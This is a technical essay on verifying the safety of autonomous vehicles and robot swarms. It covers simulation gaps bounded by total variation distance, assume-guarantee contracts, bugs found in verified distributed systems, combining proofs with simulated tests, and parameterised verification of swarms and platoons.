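The gap can be added to the simulated failure probability as a number. Let P be the probability distribution of the traces that the simulator produces, Q the distribution of the traces that occur in reality, and F the set of traces that contain a failure. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of traces A:

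TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

F is one such set, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than this distance, and therefore

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q)

The inequality is standard; it also appears as a lemma in *The Simulator* (2017), a paper on sampling algorithms.

Suppose that 29,956 clean runs have given a limit of 0.0001 on P(F), and that the distance is 0.01. The real failure probability is then at most 0.0101, about a hundred times the simulated limit. Ten times as many clean runs would lower the simulated limit to 0.00001 and the total to 0.01001. Even infinitely many would leave 0.01. From here on, engineers can improve the bound noticeably only by improving the simulator, or by measuring the distance more precisely if 0.01 was a cautious estimate. (The simulated limit also has a sampling error, so the sum holds only with the confidence of the campaign.)

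Small errors at each step can produce a large distance over a whole trace. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap between the simulated and real distributions survives each step. In the worst case no more than that survives, and the distance after T steps is

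1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

A 30-second run with ten steps per second has 300 steps. With δ = 0.001 at each step, the distance over the whole run can reach 0.26. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, the engineers would need a δ of about 0.000033.

The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that all the mismatch consists of failures. If a simulator draws clouds in the wrong shapes, P and Q may be far apart even though the car drives just as safely under both. But engineers can't ignore part of the distance without evidence that it has no effect on failures.

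### Estimating the distance

Total variation distance treats any difference between two traces as complete. If every simulated car stops exactly 2.00 metres from an obstacle and every real car stops at 2.01 metres, the distance is 1, its maximum. Engineers therefore have to compare a summary of each trace, such as the closest approach to a pedestrian, sorted into a few bands. The bound stays valid if the bands determine whether a trace is a failure. The distance is then half the sum of the differences between the shares, as in this invented example:

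| Closest approach | Simulated runs | Real runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m (failure) | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 to 3 m | 5% | 9% | 4 |
| 3 to 6 m | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Over 6 m | 60% | 50% | 10 |

The differences sum to 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.10.

Using either many bands or few causes a problem. With 100 equally likely bands and 1,000 runs each in the simulator and the real world, two identical distributions would show a distance of about 0.18 by chance. With two bands, failure and no failure, the noise is small, but the distance is just the difference between the real and simulated failure probabilities. To calculate it, the engineers would need to know the real failure probability, which they were trying to find out.

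Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish simulated traces from real ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so a true accuracy of 60% shows that the distance is at least 0.2. A difference in success rates also gives a minimum distance. The rival world model in *PrimeSim* underestimated the strongest policy's success rate by 18.3 percentage points, so its distance from the conventional simulator was at least about 0.18, apart from sampling error. However, the bound requires a maximum distance, which neither method gives. Even if a classifier performs no better than chance, the distance may still be large, because the classifier may simply be a poor one.

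All these estimates are weakest for rare events. If a kind of trace occurs in one real run in 10,000 and never in the simulator, a thousand real runs will probably not contain it, so the estimated distance will not reflect it. Engineers would need 29,956 real runs without an exception to show with 95% confidence that at most one real run in 10,000 falls outside what the simulator can produce. If none of those runs failed either, they would support the safety claim directly, without the simulator.

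The basic guarantees in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) assume that the simulator represents the real dynamics exactly. The paper also provides versions that tolerate a specified amount of mismatch, but the engineers using them have to justify that amount themselves.

A different measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far apart two outcomes are, so stopping one centimetre further away counts as a small difference. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds this distance for a single step by how widely predictions vary across differently configured simulations, plus a term for mismatch that no configuration removes. A missing phone network would belong in that second term, because if every version of the simulator omits it, their predictions can agree closely and all be wrong.

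### Assessing a simulator's credibility

Since nobody can measure the whole gap, engineers assess whether a simulator is good enough for a particular use. UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. The steps below use the earlier example of 800 taxis that send help requests to twenty remote agents during a power cut.

The engineers begin with the simulator's intended use, which is to predict how many taxis will be waiting at once. That use determines how accurate each part of the simulator has to be. In its guidance *Using simulation*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York says, for example, that a simulation of sensing has to match raw sensor data closely but needs no detailed model of how the vehicle moves. The queue simulator needs realistic request rates and answering times, but tyre grip hardly matters.

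The next step is code verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. With constant request rates and answering times, the simulator should reproduce the queue calculated earlier, which levels off at 400 taxis. The engineers should also halve the time step and confirm that the results barely change. A program can pass both checks even if its inputs are unrealistic.

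Validation compares the simulator's results with measurements from the world. The engineers set the inputs from some recorded outages and check how well the simulator predicts the queue in others. They should decide beforehand how large an error they will accept, because people who have built a simulator tend to excuse its errors. They should also check the quantity the claim is about, here the longest waits, because a simulator can match the average wait and still be badly wrong about the longest ones.

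The fourth step is to work out how uncertain inputs affect the result. If an agent may take 25 to 40 seconds per request instead of exactly 30, the twenty agents can answer 30 to 48 requests a minute, and the queue levels off at 320 to 500 taxis. The claim then has to hold for a queue of 500. This range covers only uncertainty in the inputs, so the engineers should add an allowance for the errors they found in validation.

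Finally, the engineers write down the conditions in which the simulator has been validated. If the recorded outages involved at most 200 taxis and a working phone network, the simulator has not been validated for 800 taxis or for a night when calls don't get through. The engineers can still use it to look for possible failures in those conditions, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. New driving software, a larger fleet or a different way of sorting requests can each invalidate the earlier measurements, and the engineers then have to repeat the affected steps.

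## Proving a property of the whole from contracts on the parts

A proof covers every trace of a model, but a model of a whole vehicle, with its sensors, programs, brakes and surroundings, is usually too large to reason about as a whole. Engineers can instead prove a small statement about each component and then prove that these statements together imply the property they want for the composed system. Each statement has to mention the component's surroundings, because no component works everywhere. For example, brakes that stop a car on a dry road may not stop it on ice.

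### What a contract is

A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of traces in which the component's surroundings behave as it requires, and the guarantee G is the set of traces in which the component does what its supplier promises. A component M satisfies the contract if

for every trace σ that M can produce: σ ∈ A ⟹ σ ∈ G

If a contract's assumption fails, the component may do anything and still satisfy the contract. For example, a car's brakes can satisfy a contract that assumes a dry road even if the car slides into a wall on ice. The claim that every component satisfies its contract is therefore weak until someone has also checked the assumptions.

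Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed an early mathematical model of contracts for embedded systems, and Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for system design*, set out to unify the results that had accumulated since. One of the basic notions is refinement, which tells engineers when they can replace one contract with another. A contract (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if

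A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ G₂

One contract refines another if it assumes no more than the other and guarantees at least as much wherever the other applies. For example, "at least 6 m/s² of braking on dry or wet roads" refines "at least 5 m/s² on dry roads". A manufacturer can fit brakes that satisfy the first contract into a design proved with the second without repeating the proof.

### Joining two contracts

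Suppose that component 1 supplies an input to component 2, and that their contracts are (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). The composed system guarantees that both components satisfy their contracts. Its assumption is

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)

where ¬G is the set of traces outside G. The first term requires the surroundings to meet both assumptions. The other two contain traces in which a component gets what it assumed but doesn't deliver what it guaranteed. Correct components never produce such traces, so including them does no harm, and it allows one component's guarantee to take over part of the other's assumption. If every trace in G₁ is also in A₂, then

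A₁ = (A₁ ∩ G₁) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ⊆ (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁)

and the composed system needs nothing from its surroundings beyond A₁. Component 1's guarantee has discharged component 2's assumption.

One component's guarantee may also only partly satisfy another's assumption. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two buffers in series. The first assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. The second assumes that o is at most 1 and guarantees that its output o′ is at most o. An input of 2 could make o too large for the second buffer, so the pair needs a stricter assumption than the first buffer alone. The paper's software tool, also called Pacti, computes a contract for the pair that assumes i is at most 1 and guarantees that o′ is at most i. The internal signal o no longer appears, which keeps contracts readable when engineers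 join many components.

Pacti can also compute the quotient, which is a contract for a missing component, from the contracts for the whole system and its other components. Incer and colleagues used this operation to derive how reliably a car's camera system must detect pedestrians, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies the same operations to aerospace design. The 2023 version of Pacti requires assumptions and guarantees to be linear inequalities, which is a restriction for vehicles because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

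### When each component relies on the other

Two components often depend on each other. Suppose two robots carry a table, and each guarantees a speed of at most 1 m/s on the assumption that the other's speed is at most 1 m/s. These contracts don't prove that both robots are slow, even though each guarantee matches the other robot's assumption. If both run at 3 m/s, neither assumption holds, so both satisfy their contracts.

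The reasoning becomes sound if each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. Let x(t) and y(t) be the speeds at time step t, and let the contracts be

x(t) ≤ 1 if y(s) ≤ 1 for every s < t

y(t) ≤ 1 if x(s) ≤ 1 for every s < t

Suppose a robot breaks the limit, and let t be the first step when this happens. Both robots kept to the limit at every earlier step, so both assumptions hold at t, and both contracts require a speed of at most 1 at t. This is a contradiction, so neither robot ever breaks the limit. Only one of the two contracts needs the delay, because its guarantee at step t then satisfies the other's assumption at the same step.

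This argument needs a first step at which a guarantee fails, so it works for safety properties but not for liveness. For example, two robots at a doorway might each guarantee to go through eventually if the other does. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts, and there is no first step at which either has failed to go through eventually. The argument works again if each robot must instead go through by step 100, provided that the other has not already missed that deadline. However, a robot that only waits for the other then breaks its contract.

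Pacti does not join two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs. This rules out unsound circular arguments, but also some that a delay would make sound.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

Consider an invented car that travels at 10 m/s and has to stop at least 2 metres before a stationary obstacle.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | The obstacle is in view | The measured distance is at most 1 m off |
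| Braking program | It receives the measurements | It commands full braking when the measured distance falls to 18 m |
| Brakes | The road is dry | They slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |

The engineers also assume that full braking begins at most 0.5 seconds after the measured distance reaches 18 metres. They calculated the trigger distance as

10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) + 1 + 2 = 5 + 10 + 1 + 2 = 18 m

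The four terms are the distance covered during the delay, the braking distance, the sensing error and the margin. The proof starts when the measurement reaches 18 metres, at which point the obstacle is at least 17 metres away. The car covers at most 15 metres before it stops, so it stops at least 2 metres from the obstacle.

Another team then adds a video recorder that sends its data over the same bus, the cable shared by the car's computers. Brake messages now have to wait, which increases the delay to 0.9 seconds. The car needs 9 + 10 + 1 = 20 metres to be sure of avoiding a collision, even without the margin, but it still starts to react at 18. If the obstacle is really 17 metres away at that point, the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s. Even with a perfect sensor, the car hits it at about 3.2 m/s. The margin covers delays only up to 0.7 seconds.

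The sensor, the braking program and the brakes all satisfied their contracts, and the recorder also worked. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is now false. Rushby used his components A, B and C to describe this kind of unanticipated interaction.

The delay was vulnerable because no component guaranteed it. Suppose the bus had its own contract, guaranteeing delivery within 0.2 seconds if total traffic stayed below 60% of capacity. The existing components use 40% and the recorder up to 35%, so the total could reach 75%. The condition in the bus's contract would no longer be guaranteed, and the engineers would find this out when they recalculated the composition instead of on the road. Somebody still has to recognise that the recorder uses the bus and therefore needs a contract too.

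To allow for such omissions, Black and Koopman proposed deriving local component goals whose conjunction is equivalent to the system's safety goal, and adding an unknown element X for whatever the local goals miss. The aim is then to make X as small as possible. Rushby considers this too simple an account of how local goals combine when components interact. In the braking example, X would have to include the recorder's effect on the bus, and nothing in the three local goals indicates that effect.

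### Where the bugs in verified systems were

Real software with machine-checked proofs has failed in similar ways. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service can survive the loss of one. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and deliberately disrupting the network and the disk.

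| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The program expected to receive each request in one piece and crashed when only part had arrived |
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to execute each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reported success after the program that checks proofs had crashed |
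| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row is good evidence for proof. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in them. They found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs. They don't compare the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

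The first row gives examples of failures that a false assumption can cause. Three of the bugs appeared in Verdi when a computer that had been offline asked the others for the requests it had missed. If it had missed about 200, the reply was too large for a buffer, and a server crashed. The developers enlarged the buffer. At about 2,500 missed requests, the reply exceeded the largest packet the network allows, and the computer in charge stopped answering its clients. After that fix, a lag of more than 500,000 requests used up the memory reserved for function calls, and the computer in charge crashed. Another computer would then take over and could crash in the same way, until the whole system was down.

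That last failure occurred in code that a program had generated from verified code. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs. As with the delay on the car's bus, the limit was on a resource, and a test with a small load would not have reached it.

The developers' replies closely fit the definition of a contract. Chapar's developers answered that their consistency guarantee holds if the network has the stated properties. This is correct, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. IronFleet's developers disagreed that the missing requirement in their specification was a bug, because they understood the specified property differently. Fonseca and colleagues showed what the gap could allow by changing seven lines so that IronFleet no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the proof still passed.

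Engineers can use the same technique to search for missing requirements. The researchers built a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and reruns the verification. If the proof still passes, no verified property depends on the disabled piece, and engineers should ask why it was there. The tool needed 18 attempts on average to reproduce the IronFleet problem for one function and 8,015 for another. It can reveal only requirements that the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code but left out of the specification. It would not have revealed the need for a limit on waiting taxis, because no code implemented one.

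Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the systems are about ten years old, but the explanation for the pattern applies more widely. A mistake in verified code survives only if a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it, whereas a single mistake in unverified code is enough to cause a bug. It therefore makes sense to concentrate testing on the parts the proof does not cover. The researchers' test suite does this and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

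### Protecting the assumptions

One remedy is to prevent components from interfering with each other. Rushby lists three kinds of interference inside a computer system: a component may write into another's memory, disturb its messages on the bus, or monopolise the processor. Partitioning gives each component a fixed share of the memory, bus or processor and enforces the limits. A bus, for instance, can run on a timetable in which each component sends only in its own slots. If the timetable repeats every 0.1 seconds, a brake message that fits into its slot waits at most 0.1 seconds, however much video the recorder produces. The recorder's data may pile up, but the delay assumption stays true, and the engineers can add components without repeating the braking proof.

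Partitioning can waste capacity, since a reserved slot stays empty when its owner has nothing to send. It is also impractical for some resources. A company cannot give each of eight hundred taxis its own remote operator, although it could reserve some operators for each district so that a blackout in one would not delay answers in the others. Partitioning also doesn't stop components from affecting each other physically, so the recorder might still drain the battery or heat the braking computer.

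Rushby suggested, under the heading "Crazy Idea", that engineers should first build and verify defences like partitioning, to create an environment in which local properties "may safely compose (well, reasonably safely)". The safety case would then rest on both the proofs about the components and the evidence that the defences work. The bugs described above make the idea seem more reasonable. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and none of the 11 bugs in the connecting code. Its developers had also proved that its messages always fit into a network packet.

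Where engineers can't enforce an assumption, they can write it down and monitor it while the system runs. A program in the car could measure the age of each brake message and treat the bus as faulty when the delay exceeds 0.5 seconds. If the car then slowed to 8.5 m/s, a trigger distance of 18 metres would again be enough, with the full margin, for a delay of 0.9 seconds. But the monitor has to detect the delay before the obstacle appears, and it can check only assumptions that somebody has written down.

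### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Engineers rarely have a proof for every component. They may have a proof about the control program, simulated runs of the camera and a data sheet for the brakes. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such evidence into one probability for the whole system. Each piece of evidence supplies a lower limit p on the probability that a run satisfies a contract, and a confidence c in that limit. The evidence can take three forms:

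- Tests in simulation, with scenarios drawn at random and p calculated as a Clopper–Pearson limit.
- Proofs in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A proof that passes gives p = 1.
- Assumptions, for which the user simply states p and c, for example on the basis of a manufacturer's tests.

To join two contracts, the tool uses the union bound. The first contract fails with probability at most 1 − p₁ and the second with probability at most 1 − p₂, so the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the two. Both therefore hold with probability at least

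p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is true even if the failures have a common cause. The tool also multiplies the two confidences, and for this step Vin and colleagues assume that all the evidence was gathered independently. This assumption hardly changes the result. Two confidences of 99.9% multiply to 99.8%, and without independence the result would still round to 99.8%. A mistake that affects all the evidence matters more. If several tests used the same faulty simulator, for example, the individual confidences would be wrong before the tool combined them.

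Their first case study is a simplified emergency braking system that has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Three sensors measure the distance. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, the laser is guaranteed to be accurate in weather without rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. The program uses the median of the three measurements. If two of them are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the third one is. The researchers proved this in Lean, so they had to test the distance estimate only when at least one of the two guarantees didn't apply, which was about 65% of the scenarios. They also proved that the control program brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the brakes respond as specified with 99% probability.

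After eight hours of simulation, the lower limit on the distance estimate was 95.59%. Including the brakes lowers this to 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of computing gave 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55%. Both figures have a confidence of 99.8%.

The method may account for less of the improvement than it appears to. The sensor guarantees should have covered about a third of the baseline test's scenarios, which would then have had no failures. The test that contained only the difficult scenarios had a failure rate of 5.4%, so if the guarantees held in the simulator, the baseline should have failed in about 3.6% of runs. Instead, it failed in 220 of 3,594 counted runs, or 6.1%, and chance alone can hardly explain the difference. Either the two tests drew their scenarios differently, or the simulated sensors did not meet their guarantees, in which case the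 94.59% depends on a false assumption. With a failure rate of 3.6%, the baseline would have reached about 94.4%, almost the same as the combined method.

Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as testing the system as a monolith, but it too counted errors in the distance estimate and used the assumed figure for the brakes. Many such errors are harmless, so a test that counted only the runs in which the car came too close might have given a higher limit than either method.

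The second case study gives a cleaner comparison. A simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position by satellite and by camera, and each estimate is assumed to be accurate to within 0.3 metres under certain conditions. All the required conditions, including limits on the wind, held in 53% of the scenarios. A proof covered these, and the researchers spent the eight hours on the remaining 47%. No run failed with either method.

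| Method | Runs simulated | Runs counted as passed | Lower limit (99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1,752 | 1,752 | 99.61% |
| Tests and proof | 1,738 | 3,718 | 99.81% |

The proof allowed the tool to count 1,980 scenarios as passed without simulating them. This halved the upper limit on the failure probability, from 0.39% to 0.19%. In general, if a proof covers a share q of the scenarios, each simulated run counts for 1/(1 − q) runs. Covering half the scenarios therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of simulated runs, and a hundredfold gain requires a proof that covers 99% of them. The difficult scenarios, where sensors have no guarantees, are usually the last that a proof can cover.

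The combined result's higher limit also depends on the 0.3-metre sensor guarantees and the assumption about how the drone responds to commands, neither of which the test of the whole drone needed. Both are placeholders for a manufacturer's specification or a wind-tunnel test that somebody would still have to supply. If either is wrong, 99.81% may be too high, but 99.61% is still correct for the simulated drone.

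Both results apply only to the simulator. Vin and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave the sim-to-real gap to future work. If the total variation distance between simulated and real traces were 0.01, as in the earlier example, the limit on the drone's real failure probability would be about 1.2% with the proof and 1.4% without it.

The results also depend on the assumptions of the system's own contract. In the braking study, one assumption is that the car in front never slows down faster than the car behind can. If the car in front hits a wall and stops at once, the contract does not apply, so a collision would not violate it.

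The researchers spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the proofs for the similarly complex drone study in a few minutes. Mistakes by the AI can waste time, but they can't get a false theorem accepted, because ScenicProver generates the statement to be proved from the contracts and Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. If proofs become this quick to write, most of the remaining work will be in choosing the contracts and checking that their assumptions are true.

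### How the limit falls with the number of contracts

If each contract i holds with probability at least pᵢ, the union bound implies that all N contracts hold together with probability at least p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1). For ten contracts that each hold with probability at least 0.999, this lower bound is 10 × 0.999 − 9 = 0.990. The next table compares this with the result for independent failures.

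| Contracts at 0.999 each | Union bound | If failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 |

If each contract holds with probability 0.999, assuming independence barely improves on the union bound for ten contracts, so there is little reason to risk the assumption. For a thousand, the union bound no longer supports any claim. It can greatly overstate the chance of a failure when failures tend to coincide, because a thousand contracts that always fail together all hold with probability 0.999.

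In a fleet of 800 taxis with one tested contract each, a probability of 0.999 that each contract holds guarantees only 0.2 for the fleet. To guarantee 0.9999 for the fleet, each contract would have to fail in at most one run in 8 million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 24 million runs without a failure. A proved contract has p = 1, so it does not lower the bound for the whole system, however many copies of the component the system contains.

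## Proving a property for any number of agents

The contracts in the previous section apply to a fixed number of components, but a company may add taxis to its fleet every month. In the earlier example of a power cut, checks with 2, 5 and 20 taxis would all pass, although half the taxis in a fleet of 800 end up waiting. Engineers who checked each size separately would have to keep checking for as long as the fleet grew. The alternative is parameterised verification, a proof that a property holds for every number of identical agents.

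### Two robots pass and three fail

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) show that checking a swarm of one size may reveal little about a swarm of the next size. They used a model checker on the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm of simple robots together by wireless contact alone. Each robot drives straight ahead and regularly checks which other robots are in range. If fewer than α respond, it turns round to avoid leaving the swarm. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

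In the model, the robots move one square at a time on a small grid whose edges wrap around. At first, each robot detects others only in the eight squares around it, and α is 1. The property requires every robot to be in contact infinitely often, so a robot may lose contact but must always regain it. This is a liveness property, and a counterexample is a loop in which some robot stays out of contact forever. The result depended on the order in which the robots moved.

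| How the robots move | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in any order that never excludes a robot for good | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, once each per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All at once | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues first expected the first row of the table to be the most realistic, but later chose the last. They argued that real robots drive at almost the same speed and check for contact several times per step, so two robots that lose each other react at nearly the same moment. The argument is sensible, but they made it after seeing the failures, and the only success in the table depends on it.

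In one failing trace with three robots, two drive north together. The third sets off south, loses contact after one step, turns round and follows them at the same speed forever. The other two never turn back for it because each still has a neighbour. This can't happen with only two robots, because both lose contact at the same time and turn round. Neither doubling the wireless range nor raising α to 2 removed the failure.

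They then copied the settings and starting positions from the failing traces into a simulation without the small grid and saw the same kind of run each time. The flaw was already known from earlier work on the algorithm, and simulations of larger swarms also lose robots in some runs. Model checking also showed that no run of the two-robot model fails when both robots move at once, which simulation could not show.

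Larger swarms had too many states to check. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot has 25 positions, 4 directions and 2 modes, so 200 possible states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and ten would have about 10²³. The checks took under a second for two robots moving simultaneously and sometimes more than an hour for three. Ten years later, *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) noted that the latest work in this series, which added probabilities, was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

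The property would also need to change for larger swarms. Dixon and colleagues point out that four robots could split into two pairs and still satisfy it, because every robot would have a neighbour. Proving it for any number of robots would therefore not show that the swarm stays together.

### Why no method works for every system

*Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) showed that the general problem is undecidable. No program can take any description of an agent and any property and always answer correctly whether the property holds for every number of agents.

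A row of agents can act as a computer, with each agent storing one symbol of memory and communicating only with its neighbours. A row of n agents can run any program that needs at most n symbols of memory, and it stops harmlessly if the program needs more. Suppose the bad event is that the program finishes. For a given n there are finitely many joint states, so a model checker can in principle find out whether the bad event can happen, but adding even one more agent might change the answer. Deciding whether it can happen for at least one n means deciding whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

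The result does not rule out proving a property of a particular system or finding a method that always works on a restricted class of systems.

### Cutoffs and counters

Some classes of system have a cutoff, a number c such that if a property holds for every number of agents up to c, it holds for any number. Engineers then need to check only the systems with up to c agents. A cutoff exists if adding agents beyond c cannot cause any new behaviour that is relevant to the property.

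Another method is counter abstraction, which records how many agents are in each state instead of which ones. Suppose 800 robots share a doorway with a lamp. A robot may enter only when the lamp is green. Entering turns it red, leaving turns it green again, and the robots act one at a time. The property to prove is that two robots are never in the doorway together. A model that tracks every robot has 2⁸⁰¹ combinations of positions and lamp colours. The abstract model records only the colour and whether the doorway contains no robots, one or "many". The only possible change from "green, none" is to "red, one", and the only possible change from there is back to "green, none". "Many" therefore never occurs, and since the argument doesn't depend on there being 800 robots, it holds for any number. This proof too depends on an assumption about timing, because if the robots could act at the same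 moment, two might see the green lamp and enter together.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a method for verifying a swarm of any size by checking one abstract model, which may be much smaller than the original. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried it on the alpha algorithm.

However, "many" can mean 2 or 800. In the taxi example, the remote agents can handle 40 requests a minute but not 80. An abstract model that treats both as "many" would show a possible failure even for a fleet small enough to be safe. To avoid this, the engineers would have to count more finely, which would make the model larger again.

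In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano found that the problem is also undecidable in general when the agents behave probabilistically. Their procedure is therefore partial, meaning it does not always give an answer.

### Finding the size at which a behaviour emerges

Some behaviours, such as flocking, may appear only when there are enough agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, therefore ask a different question. Let S(n) be the swarm with n agents. They call a property φ an emergent behaviour of the swarm if there is a threshold t such that

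S(n) satisfies φ for every n ≥ t

The decision problem is to find such a threshold or show that none exists. The definition also fits harmful behaviour. In the simplified taxi queue, "at least 100 taxis end up waiting" is true for every fleet of 500 or more taxis, because the remote agents can keep up with only 400.

Every agent in the model is a copy of one template. An agent's state consists of a private state, such as "searching", and a position on a finite grid that wraps around at the edges. A protocol lists the actions the agent may take in each state. The agent's next state depends on its current state and action, the shared environment, and the set of actions that agents within range are taking. All agents act at the same time.

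A set does not record how often something occurs, so five neighbours taking the same action have the same effect as one. Adding a twin that starts in the same state as an existing agent and always copies it therefore leaves the other agents' behaviour unchanged. This means that enlarging the swarm can add behaviours but never remove them. It also means that the model can't directly represent the queue of taxis, because its environment responds to eighty simultaneous requests as it would to one.

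The procedure has three steps:

1. Build an abstract model that tracks individually only the m agents the property mentions. For the rest, it records which states are occupied but not by how many agents, so it stays finite however large the swarm is.
2. Unfold this model into a tree of possible runs. Cut off each run once it has repeated a cycle so often that the property can't distinguish further repetitions. The more deeply the property nests words like "eventually" and "always", the more repetitions it can distinguish.
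3. Count how many agents it takes to act out every branch of the tree. The largest count, plus m, is the number t.

The property has the same truth value for every swarm size from t upwards, so an ordinary model checker can decide it for all these sizes by checking a swarm of exactly t agents. Engineers who also need the property for smaller swarms can check those sizes one by one.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the beta algorithm, which the inventor of alpha designed to overcome the flaw described above. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its neighbours still detect the lost robot. If fewer than β do, it turns round. Otherwise, it makes a random 90-degree turn if it has gained neighbours, and drives on if it has not. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot. On a 5 × 5 grid with β = 0, they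 calculated a threshold of 16. They write that a model checker would return "false" for 16 robots, and conclude that no swarm of 16 or more settles into a stable cluster.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The property requires a stable cluster in every possible run, so "false" means only that some run does not produce one. The choice of β also matters. Under the rule as stated, a robot never turns round when β is 0, because no count is below zero, and such robots could plausibly drift apart. The full encoding of the algorithm may differ from this simplified statement. The grid also has only 25 squares, so a thousand robots fit on it only if they can share squares, whereas a real swarm of that size would spread out.

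Checking 16 robots may also be difficult. Even with alpha's 200 states per robot, they would have about 6.6 × 10³⁶ joint states. Model checkers don't have to visit every state separately, but Dixon and colleagues' checker took up to an hour for 8 million. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet implemented their procedure, so their contribution is mainly theoretical. They showed that, for this class of swarms, a finite calculation can settle the question for all large sizes.

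Later work covers agents that behave probabilistically or fail. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) identifies emergent properties of swarms whose agents behave probabilistically, and tests an implementation on an ant-inspired algorithm for covering an area. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that adds faulty robots to an alpha swarm of unknown size and finds the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the swarm loses its properties. For a real fleet, this ratio may be more useful than a proof that assumes every robot works.

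### A disturbance that grows from car to car

Grids are a poor model of road traffic, where speeds and distances vary continuously. The corresponding property for a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another, is string stability. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance, such as a brief drop in speed, does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle.

Suppose the first car briefly slows down by 1 m/s, and each follower slows down by 1.1 times as much as the car in front of it. The k-th follower then slows down by 1.1ᵏ m/s.

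| Follower | 1st | 5th | 10th | 20th | 30th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in speed (m/s) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17.4 |

If the lead car in a platoon travelling at 20 m/s slows by 1 m/s, and each follower slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead, the 32nd follower has to stop. A test with two cars looks harmless, because the follower slows by only 0.1 m/s more than the leader. With a factor of 0.9, the twentieth follower would slow by only 0.12 m/s.

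Unlike the test of two robots, a test of two cars can settle the question for any number of cars if the tester measures how much the second car amplifies a disturbance from the first, and not just whether they collide. This is because the amplification factor is the same from each car to the next, as long as the cars are identical and respond in proportion to the disturbance.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, did this for seven car models from 2018. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. They drove more than 1,200 miles, mostly with one test car following another, and fitted a model to the results. Without its delay term, the model is

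acceleration = k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(u − v)

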